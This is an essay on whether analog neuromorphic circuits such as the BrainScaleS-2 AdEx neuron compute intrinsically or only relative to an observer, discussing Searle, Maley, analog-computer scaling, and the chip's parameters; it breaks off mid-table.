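# Do analog silicon neurons compute only relative to an observer?

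## What "observer-relative" means, and what a silicon neuron does

A silicon neuron is an electronic circuit whose voltages or currents change over time like those in a model of a neuron. Neuromorphic engineers build these circuits, often hundreds to a chip, to run models of brain tissue at high speed and to test brain-inspired methods of computing. An ordinary digital computer can run the same models, but it stores the neuron's voltage as binary digits and calculates each new value. In an analog silicon neuron, a real voltage rises and falls instead.

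The difference bears on a dispute in the philosophy of mind about whether a physical system computes because of facts about the system, or only because somebody reads its states in a certain way. The American philosopher John Searle held that computation depends on the reading. If he was right, a digital simulation of a brain computes only because people attach a meaning to its voltages. People also interpret analog chips, though these look like an exception. Users convert volts on the chip into millivolts in a cell, and microseconds into milliseconds, and the circuits follow simplified equations that somebody chose.

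A feature is *intrinsic* if a system has it because of its own physical organisation, regardless of what anyone thinks about it. A feature is *observer-relative* if the system has it only because someone assigns the system a use, label or meaning. Searle's usual example of an intrinsic feature is mass. In *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992), he points out that an object would keep its mass if everyone died, but it is a bathtub only for people who use it or regard it as one. Money is a clearer example because the physical object contributes so little to its value. A banknote is worth five dollars only as long as people treat it that way. The blog post *consciousness, information theory, and brain bugs* (2013) quotes a book review in which Searle says that marriage, property and money have "an observer-relative existence", unlike mountains.

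Searle grants that intrinsic features make some objects better bathtubs than others, so "observer-relative" does not mean arbitrary.

### Searle's argument

Searle (1990), in *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, asked what sort of fact about a brain could make it *be* a digital computer. He did not doubt that a computer can simulate a brain, as it can simulate the weather. He took his definition of a digital computer from Alan Turing, whose machine rewrites 0s and 1s on a tape, one square at a time, under the control of a program. A home computer contains no tape and no 0s and 1s, only physical states that somebody treats as 0s and 1s. Searle borrowed the philosopher Ned Block's example of an electrical gate in which 4 volts counts as 1 and 7 volts counts as 0, an assignment Block himself called conventional.

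The silicon alone doesn't determine which logical function a gate computes, because that also depends on the convention for reading voltages as 1s and 0s. A gate that puts out 7 volts only when both of its inputs are at 7 volts computes AND if 7 volts counts as 1. Under Block's assignment, where 7 volts counts as 0, the same gate computes OR.

Searle drew a modest-looking conclusion from such cases and then a deeper one. If being a computer is only a matter of assigning 0s and 1s, then everything is a computer. The wall behind him was running WordStar, a word processor of the day, because some pattern in the movement of its molecules had the same form as the program. Philosophers call this a triviality argument: if mappings are free, almost any physical system implements almost any computation. (A mapping is a rule that pairs physical states of a system with states of a model or computation;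 the philosopher Hilary Putnam had already published a theorem of this kind in 1988.)

But Searle's main argument does not depend on the wall, so ruling out the wall does not answer it. In the address he thought that a tighter definition of computation would probably exclude the wall, and in the 1992 book he no longer considered the problem serious. He wrote there that a genuine implementation needs a causal structure that supports counterfactuals, which are claims about what the system would have done with different input. The wall lacks that structure because it does nothing in response to a keypress.

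Searle's main argument is that syntax, the classification of physical states as symbols, is not a physical feature in the way that mass and gravity are. Computational states "are not discovered within the physics, they are assigned to the physics". He argues that describing a system only in terms of discrete states and transitions, without mentioning symbols, does not help, since a state still counts as computational only relative to a role that someone gives it. Searle accepts that scientists could discover in a brain a pattern of events with the same structure as a text editor running on his computer. But he holds that the pattern *functions* as a text editor only relative to someone who uses or regards it as one, just as a rock with the shape of a chair becomes a chair when somebody sits on it or regards it as one.

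Searle also argued that the 0s and 1s cause nothing themselves, because the voltages do all the causing. This creates no difficulty for an ordinary computer, whose user interprets the voltages as symbols. A brain has no such user, and Searle thought that theorists who describe it as a computer tacitly assume a little man inside it who reads the symbols.

Searle's argument depends heavily on his definition of computation as the manipulation of symbols, from which his conclusion follows quickly. Many philosophers now reject that definition and define computation by the causal organisation of a mechanism. Bishop and Nasuto defend Searle's side against them in *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026), a paper prompted by Alexander Lerchner's 2026 argument that computation needs a mapmaker. They argue that even given a mechanism, someone has to decide which physical differences count as different states,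 where the system ends and how its states map onto the computation, and that the physical facts alone do not settle these questions. That may be so, but a decision about how to describe something can still be right or wrong once someone has made it, and it is not obvious that every such decision is observer-relative in the way a banknote's value is.

The most useful passage in Searle's address for understanding silicon neurons contrasts computers with carburetors. A manufacturer can make a carburetor out of brass or steel, but nobody would try to make one out of pigeons, because a carburetor has to produce a certain physical effect. Searle thought the physics of a computer matters only in that it must allow 0s and 1s to be assigned to it, so a computer could be made of pigeons. A silicon neuron could be like either one. If it is defined by a physical effect, namely a voltage that responds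 to current in a particular way, then it resembles the carburetor, and the argument about syntax does not apply to it.

### Digital computers only, or analog ones too?

The 1990 address never discusses analog computation. Its definition of a computer refers to 0s and 1s, and its fallback version refers to discrete states. The corresponding chapter of the 1992 book is limited in the same way. A reader of only these texts could conclude that Searle's argument does not cover analog devices.

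In March 1990 the biologist John Maynard Smith reviewed Roger Penrose's *The Emperor's New Mind* in The New York Review of Books and explained that "analog" once had a different meaning. An analog computer was any device that used a physical analogue of the thing under study. Engineers studied the stresses in a beam by looking at soap bubbles, and the vibrations of an aircraft wing by measuring the current in an electrical circuit that behaved like the wing. Maynard Smith's examples also included match sticks and bits of string. John Searle replied in a letter to the Review that if those can be analog computers, "then just about anything can be an analog computer". He also objected to the idea that the brain uses representations in analog computing, because something is a representation only insofar as an agent uses it as one, and it was unclear who that agent would be.

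These are separate objections, and the one about match sticks is weak. A row of match sticks can stand for a sum because lengths add up when you lay them end to end. The sticks could be wood, plastic or chalk, but they must have length. Their material can vary only in the way a carburetor's can, which falls well short of "just about anything". Maynard Smith made the related reply that an adjustable circuit that predicts the behaviour of mechanical systems is a computer, though not a digital one, whereas nobody can use a digestive tract to simulate an airplane.

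The objection about representation is harder to answer. Nothing in a current makes it a current *about* a wing. Searle therefore has an argument about meaning that applies to analog devices, but his argument about syntax does not carry over to them without further work. In his 1992 book, he lists voltage levels among the "intrinsic physical features" of a machine, so an analog circuit whose behaviour consists only of voltage levels and currents would seem to have at least its behaviour intrinsically.

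### Label, scale and model

Much of the difficulty comes from confusing different things that an observer may supply. One is the label, which determines what a state represents. An observer can use the same oscillating circuit to represent an aircraft wing or a car's suspension without changing it.

Another is the scale. Someone who reads a neuron's voltage off a chip needs conversion factors for voltages, currents and times, and usually an offset, because zero on the chip need not correspond to zero in the cell. These choices make up the *scaling convention*. The voltage conversion is an affine map, which means it multiplies by a constant and adds a constant, like the conversion from Celsius to Fahrenheit.

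The model, by contrast, is the choice of which variables to track and which equation relates them. Someone describing a circuit may treat it as having two changing quantities or two hundred, and may include or exclude the power supply. The decisions about states and boundaries that Bishop and Nasuto list are mostly decisions about the model.

Labels, scales and equations leave very different amounts to the observer. Physics hardly limits which labels an observer can assign. An engineer can choose any scale at the outset, but once one microsecond on the chip stands for one millisecond in the cell, every interval on the chip corresponds to a definite interval in the cell, and a prediction about it can fail. An equation that someone chooses as a model can fail to fit the circuit whatever units they use. If the circuit's voltage rises in a straight line, for example, multiplying it by a constant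 or adding an offset will not turn the line into an exponential curve.

Yasemin Erden, a philosopher who defends Searle, would resist this division. Her *Models, maps and metaphors* compares a model to a map, which depends on scaling, interpretation, boundaries and a selection of what to show, and concludes that a model needs an observer as much as a metaphor does. She is surely right about models as descriptions. But her supporting argument, which draws on Kant, is that without an observer there could be no judgements about anything, including computation. That would apply to judgements of mass as well, and Searle's contrast needs mass to be intrinsic. Searle has a better answer, reported in a 2025 Quillette essay on his work, which is that people need language to state a brute fact, but the fact is distinct from the statement. The same should hold for an equation. People wrote it down,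 but whether a given voltage obeys it is a separate question.

### The neuron and the AdEx equations

A neuron keeps a voltage across its outer membrane because the concentrations of charged atoms (ions) differ between inside and outside. At rest this *membrane voltage* is typically around −70 millivolts, with the inside negative. Signals from other neurons raise or lower it. If it rises far enough, the membrane produces a *spike*, an upward swing of roughly a tenth of a volt that lasts a millisecond or two. Neurons send most of their long-distance signals as spikes.

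Many silicon neurons follow the adaptive exponential integrate-and-fire model, AdEx for short, which the neuroscientists Romain Brette and Wulfram Gerstner introduced. It has two equations. The membrane equation is

$$C\frac{dV}{dt} = -g_l(V-E_l) + g_l\Delta_T\, e^{(V-V_T)/\Delta_T} - w + I$$

and the adaptation equation is

$$\tau_w\frac{dw}{dt} = a(V-E_l) - w$$

On the left of the membrane equation, $V$ is the membrane voltage and $C$ the capacitance, the amount of charge the membrane holds per volt. Their combination $C\,dV/dt$ is the net current that charges the membrane. The right-hand side adds up where that current comes from:

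- $-g_l(V-E_l)$ is the leak. It pulls the voltage back towards a resting value $E_l$, and the further away the voltage is, the harder it pulls. The conductance $g_l$ sets its strength. With the leak alone, any gap between $V$ and $E_l$ shrinks to about 37 percent of its size in a time $\tau_m = C/g_l$, the membrane time constant.
- The exponential term produces the upstroke of a spike. It is negligible while $V$ lies well below the soft threshold $V_T$. Above that, each further rise by $\Delta_T$ multiplies the term by about 2.7, so that a rising voltage brings in more current, which makes the voltage rise faster still.
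- $w$ is the adaptation current, which in the usual case holds the voltage down after the neuron has been active.
- $I$ is the input, from other neurons or from an experimenter's electrode.

The exponential term alone would drive the voltage to infinity, so the model adds a reset rule. The neuron spikes when $V$ crosses a firing threshold. $V$ then jumps to a reset value $V_r$ and stays there for a short refractory time, and $w$ increases by an amount $b$. Between spikes, $w$ drifts towards $a(V-E_l)$ with its own time constant $\tau_w$. The model is called "adaptive" because of the jumps in $w$. Under a steady input, each spike adds to the current that opposes the next one, so the intervals between spikes grow longer, as they do in many real neurons.

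### Following an equation and calculating it

*An accurate and flexible analog emulation of AdEx neuron dynamics in silicon* (Billaudelle, Weis and colleagues, 2022) describes the neuron circuit on BrainScaleS-2, a chip from Heidelberg University. The circuit's blocks mostly correspond to terms in the AdEx equations. A capacitor holds the membrane voltage. The leak current comes from an amplifier whose output current is proportional to a voltage difference. The exponential term comes from a single transistor in its low-current regime, where its current grows exponentially with its control voltage. All these currents meet at the capacitor, whose voltage changes at a rate equal to the total current divided by the capacitance, so the circuit needs no separate adder for the sum on the right-hand side of the membrane equation.

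The correspondence is less direct for the variable $w$, which is a current in the model. The chip holds it as a voltage on another capacitor, and an amplifier turns that voltage into a current onto the membrane. So even here, it is only partly true that an analog chip copies each quantity with a quantity of the same kind.

A digital processor goes about the task differently. It has to cut time into steps, and at each step it evaluates the right-hand side with the present values and adds the resulting change. In the simplest method the rule is

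$$V_{\text{new}} = V + \frac{\Delta t}{C}\times(\text{sum of the currents})$$

Suppose that only the leak is active, the resting value is −70 millivolts, the membrane time constant is 10 milliseconds and the voltage is now −60 millivolts. With steps of 0.1 milliseconds, the processor calculates a change of −0.1 and stores −60.1, then uses that value to calculate the next one, −60.199. Each of these numbers is stored as a pattern of bits across many storage cells, so no single voltage in the machine has to fall slightly when the number does.

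Neuromorphic engineers call the analog procedure *emulation*, as opposed to numerical simulation. In *The BrainScaleS-2 Accelerated Neuromorphic System With Hybrid Plasticity*, Pehle, Billaudelle and colleagues (2022) write that while the network runs, "no differential equation gets solved". Mathematically, the voltage trace is a solution of the equation, or close to one, but the analog circuit doesn't produce it by working through steps on stored numbers. The claim applies only to the analog part of the chip, where the neurons' voltages and the currents from their synapses evolve. Spikes travel between neurons as digital packets, and each synapse stores its strength as a six-bit number.

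The analog circuit and the processor also differ causally, which bears on Searle's complaint that 0s and 1s have no causal powers. In the analog circuit, the capacitor voltage that stands for the membrane voltage is itself a cause of what happens next, since raising it makes more current leak away. In the processor, the stored number also affects what happens next, but through the physical states of many memory cells and the wiring that reads them.

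The analog match can fail. Billaudelle and colleagues found that their exponential current follows the equation across three orders of magnitude and then levels off because the components saturate. They judged the effect on spike timing to be slight, but the current levels off on the chip whatever scaling convention is used.

### A dilemma for the analog case

Both the analog chip and a digital simulation need an observer to supply the label, so the label cannot support the claim that only the chip has the neuron's dynamics intrinsically. The chip also needs an observer to supply a scale. Its resting voltage lies somewhere between 0 and 1 volt, and it runs a thousand times faster than biology. Without a scaling convention, nobody could say which biological voltage a reading stands for. If supplying that convention already counts as interpretation in Searle's sense, the analog chip is as observer-relative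 as the digital simulation, although its convention is simpler.

The defender of analog chips will answer that the convention is only a choice of units, and that the dynamics are a physical fact which chip and neuron share. What they share must be the form of the equations together with their *dimensionless groups*, which are ratios of like quantities whose value is the same in any units. The voltages differ in size and duration, and the mechanisms differ too, because the chip has transistors and the neuron has ion channels. If adaptation in a cell takes 100 milliseconds and the membrane time constant is 10 milliseconds, the ratio is 10. On the chip the times are 100 and 10 microseconds, so the ratio is also 10.

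That answer is definite but open to objection. A digital processor running the same model stores numbers with the same ratio, so the defender must explain why a voltage that obeys the equation should count for more than bits that encode such a voltage. Searle could also accept the shared form without giving up his position. He allowed that nature contains patterns for people to find, so he could count the voltage curve as one of them and still insist that the circuit is a *model of a neuron* only for the people who use it as one.

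## A general-purpose analog computer solving for a mass on a spring

Operators of analog computers converted volts into other quantities decades before anyone built BrainScaleS-2, often for simpler equations than AdEx's. A general-purpose analog computer consists of electronic elements that each perform one mathematical operation on voltages, such as adding them. The operator connects the elements with cables so that the voltages have to obey the equation of the system under study. In *Analog Computation and Representation* (2020), the philosopher Corey Maley adapts an example from a 1967 textbook, in which a force acts on a sliding block attached to a wall by a spring. Electronic Associates' *Primer on Analog Computation* (1964) uses this system to teach beginners, and so does the *Quickstart-guide* to a present-day machine.

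The equation of motion is

$$Mx'' + Bx' + Kx = y$$

where $x$ is the block's displacement from the spring's resting position, $x'$ its velocity and $x''$ its acceleration. Maley sets the mass $M$ at 1 kilogram, the friction $B$ at 3 newtons for each metre per second, the stiffness $K$ at 16 newtons per metre and the force $y$ at −80 newtons, the minus sign giving its direction. The block starts at 2 metres with a velocity of −0.64 metres per second. Once it has stopped, $x'$ and $x''$ are zero, which leaves $16x = -80$, so it comes to rest at −5 metres.

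### From the equation to the circuit

The operator starts by assuming that the acceleration, $x''$, is known. An integrator (a circuit that accumulates its input over time) turns a voltage for $x''$ into a velocity, and a second integrator turns the velocity into a displacement. The acceleration depends on the velocity, the displacement and the force, so the operator feeds these back to the start, which makes the circuit produce the acceleration it began with. Lord Kelvin had this idea around 1876, for mechanical integrators. According to Papagiannopoulos (2018), in *Computing, Modelling, and Scientific Practice*, it remained a theory because the shaft of one integrator was too weak to drive the next.

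Electronic adders and integrators normally reverse the sign of their output, and Maley's online text loses track of this in two places. It gives the first integrator's output as $x'$ when it should be $-x'$, and the constant input as −80 volts when it should be +80. It is safer to derive the circuit afresh. Let one volt stand for one unit of each quantity. The adder has to put out $x''$, and because it reverses signs, its inputs must add up to

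$$-x'' = 3x' + 16x - y$$

The other elements supply these terms:

1. The first integrator receives $x''$ and puts out $-x'$.
2. The second integrator receives $-x'$ and puts out $x$, the voltage that stands for displacement.
3. An inverter turns $-x'$ into $x'$, and a potentiometer multiplies it by 3.
4. Another potentiometer multiplies $x$ by 16.
5. Both products go to the adder, together with the constant $-y$, which is +80 volts.

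With −80 volts at the adder, the output would settle at +5, on the wrong side of the resting position.

Before the run, the operator charges the integrators' capacitors to the starting values. The output then falls from 2 volts, past −5, to just above −7 volts after about 0.84 seconds, and oscillates around −5 until it settles there.

### Amplitude and time

Most real machines could not have run this circuit without changes. At the start, the acceleration is about −110 metres per second squared, so the adder would have to output −110 volts, too much even for a hundred-volt machine. A simple potentiometer also can only reduce a voltage, so it can multiply by 0.3 but not by 3.

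Operators solved such problems by scaling. The University of Illinois' *analog computer manual* distinguishes problem variables (here, the block's displacement and its derivatives) from computer variables (the voltages on the machine). It explains that the two usually have to differ because of the equipment's limits. In Maley's example, a problem requires a value of 700. The operator multiplies everything by 0.01, so the machine works at 7 volts and the graph looks the same apart from the numbers on its axis. Drexel University's *An Analog Computer Primer* points out that values can also be too small, because errors then matter more.

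The Drexel primer gives practical reasons for changing the time scale too. A slow process wastes time, and a fast one can outrun the amplifiers or the recording equipment. Suppose the operator runs Maley's block four times slower, so that four seconds on the machine stand for one second of motion. Measured in machine time, the velocity is a quarter of what it was and the acceleration a sixteenth. The equation becomes

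$$\ddot{x} + 0.75\,\dot{x} + x = -5$$

where the dots mark rates of change in machine time. This one change solves both problems. The adder now starts at about −6.9 volts, no voltage in the circuit goes beyond 7, and neither multiplier exceeds 1.

The University of Amsterdam's *Analog computer programming* describes a console switch that changed the capacitors in the integrators, so the same problem could run slowly for a pen recorder or quickly for an oscilloscope. Problems are still scaled on the machines that Ulmann, Bournez and colleagues (2026) describe in *Analog and hybrid computing in the 21st century*. On one of them, REDAC, the range from −2 to +2 volts stands for −1 to +1. Its software can find a workable scale by running the circuit, checking whether a signal has left the permitted range, and trying again with a different scale if one has. Some operators stopped thinking in volts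 altogether. A handbook passage that Rekveld quotes in *fine distinction* treats a computer variable as a pure number between −1 and +1.

The operator divides the voltage by one constant to get a displacement and the machine time by another to get the time of the motion. The arithmetic is the same as in a silicon neuron's scaling convention. If the operator measured displacement from the wall instead of from the spring's resting position, they would also have to add an offset, as users of neuron chips do.

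The spring equation is linear, so doubling the force and the starting values doubles every later voltage, and any voltage factor works. The AdEx equation restricts the factor because its exponential term contains a voltage, $\Delta_T$. The same factor has to convert $\Delta_T$, the threshold and the resting value, so setting the circuit's exponential also sets the factor for a given cell.

Scaling also changes the machine itself, not just its description. Turning the capacitor switch changes the circuit and slows the oscillation, no matter who measures it. Reading the trace is a matter of description, but the switch's position has already determined which time factor is correct. An operator who slowed the machine fourfold but kept the old factor would predict that the block turns back after 3.4 seconds, when it actually turns back after 0.84 seconds.

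### What the voltage is about

Nothing in the circuit marks its output as a displacement. Pouly and Bournez (2020), in *A Survey on Analog Models of Computation*, set the equation of a mass on a spring beside that of an electrical resonator, a loop with an inductor, a resistor and a capacitor:

$$Lq'' + Rq' + \frac{q}{C} = V$$

Here $q$ is the charge on the capacitor. If the inductance $L$ is 1 henry, the resistance $R$ 3 ohms, the capacitance $C$ one sixteenth of a farad and the source voltage $V$ −80 volts, the equation has the same numbers as Maley's. The same cables and settings then give a charge in coulombs instead of a displacement in metres. Engineers relied on such matches. A table in *Block Programming for Physical Systems* (1966) lists resistors, springs and heat conductors with formulas of the same form, in which a current, force or heat flow is proportional to a difference between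 two ends.

A technician who found the machine running without the operator's notes could measure every voltage and work out every coefficient without learning whether it was solving for a spring or a resonator, because the difference lay only in what the operator wanted to know. The way the machine is used can also vary. *A Chronology of Analogue Computing* distinguishes machines that serve as a direct analogy of another system from those that work through its mathematics, and allows that different users might interpret the same machine in either way. So Searle is right that the label is relative to an observer in this case.

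The technician would, however, discover the circuit's *damping ratio*, $B/(2\sqrt{KM})$, which compares friction with stiffness and mass. For Maley's block it is 3/8, or 0.375. The ratio is dimensionless, so the slowed-down circuit and the resonator have the same value. It largely determines how far the output overshoots its final value, here by about 28 percent of the drop. On a rougher floor, with a friction of 10 instead of 3, the ratio would be 1.25 and the block would creep to −5 without passing it. No choice of volts per metre, offset or time factor can turn a trace that overshoots into one that doesn't. An operator could still declare that the voltage stands for the block on the rougher floor, but the readings would be wrong.

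### Two accounts of "analog"

Maley uses the spring circuit to ask what makes a computer analog. He builds on the philosopher David Lewis, whose *Analog and Digital* (1971) gives the example of an operator entering a number by setting a variable resistor to 137 ohms. On the Lewis-Maley account, a representation is analog if the amount of some physical property specifies the represented quantity and increases as that quantity increases. A property that consistently decreases as the quantity increases also qualifies, so the account covers the voltage $-x'$ in the spring circuit. The definition ignores differences below some resolution, so the property can change in steps, and a ticking second hand is as analog as a sweeping one.

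On an analog computer, the voltage for ten is larger than the voltage for nine. A digital computer represents nine as 1001 and ten as 1010 in binary, so when a number goes from nine to ten, one voltage rises, another falls and two stay the same.

The Lewis-Maley condition is fairly weak, since it only requires preserving the order of the values. A voltage proportional to the cube of the displacement would satisfy it, but would not obey the spring equation under any choice of units. The claim that a silicon neuron shares a neuron's dynamics requires an affine map, so it is stronger than the claim that the chip is analog in Maley's sense.

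Maley argues against the rival view that "analog" just means "continuous" by pointing to old machines, some of which had parts whose output jumped between values. In one such part, a rotating arm touched a series of contacts, so the output might drop from 9.6 volts to 7.5 and then to 2.1. The part worked alongside the continuous elements without a converter, and 7.5 volts still stood for 7.5. *Analog Computing for the 21st Century* (2023) also separates the term from how a machine represents values. It uses "analog" to refer to building a model, and its examples include machines that connected computing elements in the analog manner but held their values in binary.

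Papagiannopoulos defends a version of the continuity view. He objects that accounts based on analogy leave out nomograms, which are printed charts with graduated scales. To combine resistances of 42 and 56 ohms in parallel, an engineer lays a ruler across those two values and reads 24 off a third scale. He thinks this calculation doesn't depend on any relation between numbers and lengths. That seems wrong, because the ruler crosses the third scale at 24 only if the marks were drawn at the right distances.

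He takes continuity to belong to the way people read a device, not to the device itself, so it cannot supply an intrinsic difference between analog and digital machines. A reading is analog if every difference in a pointer's position counts, however small, and digital if all that counts is which of several separate regions the pointer is in. An amplifier's output is not strictly continuous, because electric charge comes in electrons, but engineers treat it as continuous, and that is enough for his purposes. His example is a circuit that solves for a damped mass on a spring. The computation is analog with an oscilloscope at the output and hybrid with a digital voltmeter, although the circuit integrates in the same way in both cases.

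### Whether representation brings the observer back

Both accounts rely on representation, and a representation seems to need someone who uses it as one. Papagiannopoulos accepts this. He thinks a navigator with an astrolabe and tables computes a position, and so does a navigator with a satellite receiver, who has less work to do. The instrument doesn't compute alone in either case. He accepts the same conclusion for Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. In his view, it only moved electrons through transistors by itself. In *Computing and modelling*, published under the spelling Papayannopoulos (2020), he calls computation an epistemic process "relative to agents".

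Maley (2022) disagrees in *How (and Why) to Think that the Brain is Literally a Computer*, which offers a test for whether a physical system computes. The system must contain physical representations, and a mechanism must manipulate them while responding only to the properties that do the representing. In the spring circuit that property is voltage, so the amplifiers qualify, but warming the circuit with a hair dryer would not count as computing with it. He argues that whether a neural system passes the test is "not a matter of perspective or semantics".

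Maley's example from nature is a moth hunted by bats. Its ear sends spikes more often as a bat's call gets louder. The moth steers away from a faint call and closes its wings or flies erratically when the call is loud. Maley takes the spike rate to represent the loudness of the call or the closeness of the bat. The moth's nervous system uses that rate whether or not a biologist is watching.

This answers Searle only if there is an observer-independent fact about which things are representations, and Maley has not shown that there is. He grants that researchers may disagree about what counts as a representation, and his earlier definition covers only what is "already taken to be a representation". He also needs the representation requirement to avoid counting almost everything as a computer. People can interpret almost any circuit with a resistor as multiplying voltages, but he says most such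 circuits do not compute because their voltages represent nothing. By the same reasoning, if a musician built the spring circuit into a synthesiser for its oscillation, and nobody took its voltages to represent anything, it would no longer compute, even if all its voltages were the same as before.

The moth is therefore a better case for Maley than the spring circuit. Searle asked which agent would use a representation in the brain, and the moth is at least a candidate. The spring circuit does nothing with its own output, which matters only to the operator. The same is true of a silicon neuron on a laboratory bench with a researcher reading its voltage. Someone defending the silicon neuron would do better to make the weaker claim that the circuit has certain dynamics, whether or not it computes. The spring circuit's damping ratio of 0.375 is a property of the circuit even if it stands for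 nothing, and so is the ratio of two time constants on a neuron chip.

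## The BrainScaleS-2 neuron: from volts to millivolts and microseconds to milliseconds

BrainScaleS-2 is less general than the machine that solved the spring equation, because users cannot rewire a neuron with cables to make it follow some other law of motion. Each of the 512 neuron circuits on a chip already contains the parts needed to implement the AdEx equations. Users can set the strength of each part and disconnect some of them. Each circuit takes up about 2,575 square micrometres of silicon.

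### What each part of the circuit does

Every term in the AdEx equations except the exponential one is linear, so most of the circuit has to turn a voltage difference into a proportional current. The usual amplifiers for this are proportional only over a narrow range. Outside that range their output flattens, so a leak current they produced would no longer follow the equation. Billaudelle and colleagues therefore control the amplifier's input transistors through the silicon body underneath them instead of the gate, the usual control terminal. The body has a weaker effect on the current, so the output stays proportional over a wider range. Variants of this amplifier appear throughout the neuron.

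| In the model | On the chip |
|---|---|
| Capacitance $C$ | A capacitor of up to about 2.47 picofarads |
| Leak, $-g_l(V-E_l)$ | An amplifier that compares the capacitor's voltage with a reference |
| Exponential term | An amplifier, a resistor and a single transistor in its low-current regime |
| Adaptation $w$, with time constant $\tau_w$ | A second capacitor with its own leak; an amplifier turns its voltage into a current onto the membrane |
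| Coupling, $a(V-E_l)$ | An amplifier that drives the second capacitor from the membrane voltage |
| Jump $b$ at each spike | A short current pulse onto the second capacitor |
| Reset to $V_r$ | A switch that connects the membrane to a reset voltage |

To produce the exponential term, an amplifier compares the membrane voltage with a reference and puts out a current. A transistor acting as a resistor turns this current into a voltage, which controls a second transistor whose current grows exponentially. The user can shift the onset of the exponential and change its steepness. The chip can also cut off the exponential current after a spike so that it doesn't work against the reset.

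Digital parts surround these circuits. A router forwards the spike packets, each carrying an address. Each synapse stores a six-bit address along with its strength and responds only to packets with a matching address, so digital memory holds much of the network's wiring diagram. Each neuron also has a small memory whose bits switch parts of the circuit on or off and set the capacitance and the refractory time. The chip sets another 24 analog values per neuron, 8 voltages and 16 currents, by converting them from ten-bit numbers.

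Electronic Visions, the Heidelberg group that builds the chip, also put two processors on it. According to the group's *The BrainScaleS-2 system*, these can read the analog voltages through converters and change any setting during a run. *Sustainable operation of research infrastructure for novel computing* (2025) describes the whole platform as an analog core inside a digital periphery. A claim that the chip has a neuron's dynamics intrinsically can therefore cover what the voltages do between spikes, but extending it to the whole network requires further argument.

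### Measured ranges and a doubtful unit

Billaudelle and colleagues measured how far they could tune 128 of the neurons. With the capacitor at its maximum, the membrane time constant ranged from 0.6 to 915 microseconds and the adaptation time constant from 22 to 853 microseconds. The leak potential could be set between 0 and 1 volt, and the firing threshold between 0.2 and 1.2 volts. The slope $\Delta_T$ could be lowered to 13 millivolts on average and raised to at least 91 millivolts, and the stimulus current reached 121 nanoamperes.

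The printed range for the coupling $a$ is 30 to 1,065 microsiemens, almost certainly a slip for nanosiemens. The leak conductance equals the capacitance divided by the membrane time constant, so the measured time constants put it between 2.7 nanosiemens and 4.1 microsiemens. If the printed unit were right, the weakest coupling on the chip would be seven times the strongest leak. At 100 millivolts above rest, that coupling would produce an adaptation current of 3 microamperes, some 25 times the largest stimulus.

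An internship report from the same laboratory, *Pre-tapeout calibration and benchmarking of simulated neuron circuits* (Dauer, 2019), supports the same conclusion. Dauer tested the circuits in simulation before manufacture and set $a$ to values between 42 and 168 nanoamperes. The ampere is an odd unit for a conductance, but the prefix is nano.

### Getting the neurons to behave

Two transistors from the same production run are never quite alike, so two neurons with identical settings behave differently. To correct for this, a calibration program measures, say, one neuron's time constant, compares it with the target, changes the setting and measures again. Pehle and colleagues plotted the characteristics of all 512 neurons on a chip. These characteristics varied widely when all the neurons had the same settings, but clustered around the targets when each neuron's settings were chosen individually.

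Billaudelle and colleagues then compared calibrated neurons with the equations. They started with only the leak, threshold and reset, and set the resting level above the threshold so that the neurons fired continuously. The intervals between spikes closely matched those they calculated from the model, for membrane time constants across two orders of magnitude.

For the full AdEx model, they used firing patterns that theorists had already worked out as targets. Each neuron received a step of constant current and had to produce one of six responses, among them regular bursts, a single burst followed by evenly spaced spikes, and "transient spiking", in which the neuron fires at the onset of the current and then stays silent. The input has the same form each time, and only the parameters distinguish the patterns. Pehle and colleagues explain that transient spiking needs both a strong coupling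 $a$ and a large jump $b$, whereas regular bursting and the single initial burst differ mainly in where the reset value lies relative to $V_T$. All 128 neurons reproduced the patterns, though the number and timing of spikes deviated slightly.

That result was not guaranteed, because people chose the equations and the parameters but could not also choose the resulting behavior. In Dauer's earlier simulations of 50 neurons with realistic manufacturing variation, only 24 produced the single spike of the transient pattern, and another 24 fired twice. Dauer also found that some of the published parameter sets did not work even in a numerical solution of the equations. The set for transient spiking led to endless bursting, and one for delayed bursting produced no spikes.

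The newest AdEx result on the platform goes in the opposite direction, from behaviour to settings. Kaiser, Müller and Schemmel (2026), in *Amortized Inference of Neuron Parameters on Analog Neuromorphic Hardware*, recorded one silicon neuron's responses to a current step under 600,000 combinations of seven settings. They trained a neural network to estimate the settings from a recording. When they ran the chip with the estimated settings, the new voltage trace usually resembled the original closely. The training used raw hardware settings between 0 and 1022, and did not require specifying which cell the voltage represented or how many millivolts a reading corresponded to.

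Estimates of the slope and the threshold from a recording were strongly correlated, so a change in one could partly make up for a change in the other. The jump $b$ remained uncertain over a wide range.

*The BrainScaleS-2 multi-chip system* (2025) and *A Unified Interconnection Network for Chiplet-Based Scaling of the BrainScaleS Neuromorphic System* (2026) are about connecting chips into larger systems. The connections carry spikes as digital events, so more of the network is digital in a larger system, but each neuron's voltage remains analog.

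### One conversion, with numbers

*Adaptive Exponential Integrate-and-Fire Model as an Effective Description of Neuronal Activity* (Brette and Gerstner, 2005) gives a set of AdEx parameters that has become standard. Brette and Gerstner took the values from a detailed computer model of a pyramidal cell, a common type of neuron in the cortex. They simulated the current injections that a physiologist would perform on a living cell. Below, "the cell" refers to this modelled cell.

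To put it on the chip, an engineer has to choose a scaling convention. A workable one is

$$V_{\text{chip}} = 10\,V_{\text{cell}} + 1.1\ \text{volts}, \qquad t_{\text{chip}} = \frac{t_{\text{cell}}}{1000}$$

The voltage factor has to be at least about 6.5, because the cell's slope is 2 millivolts and the circuit's can't go much below 13. So the engineer can't use a factor of 1, which would run the chip at the cell's own voltages. The engineer also needs an offset, because the cell's voltages are mostly negative, while the chip works between 0 and about 1.2 volts. Multiplying the resting value of −70.6 millivolts by 10 gives −706, and adding 1,100 gives 394 millivolts. The offset doesn't affect the slope, which is a difference between voltages, so 2 millivolts become 20.

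The engineer does not get to choose the factor for currents separately. Current is capacitance times the rate of change of voltage. The chip's capacitance is 2.47 picofarads and the cell's is 281, the voltage changes are ten times as large, and they take a thousandth of the time. Currents therefore grow by a factor of

$$\frac{2.47}{281}\times 10\times 1000 \approx 88$$

Conductance is current divided by voltage, so conductances grow by a tenth of that factor, about 8.8. The table shows the full conversion. Its last column uses the convention in Dauer's report, where the program that translates biological parameters into circuit settings uses the same speed-up but a voltage factor of 15 and an offset of 1.5 volts. Both chip columns assume the maximum capacitance.

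| Quantity | Cell | Chip, factor 10 | Chip, factor 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capacitance $C$ | 281 pF | 2.47 pF | 2.47 pF |
| Leak conductance $g_l$ | 30 nS | 264 nS | 264 nS |
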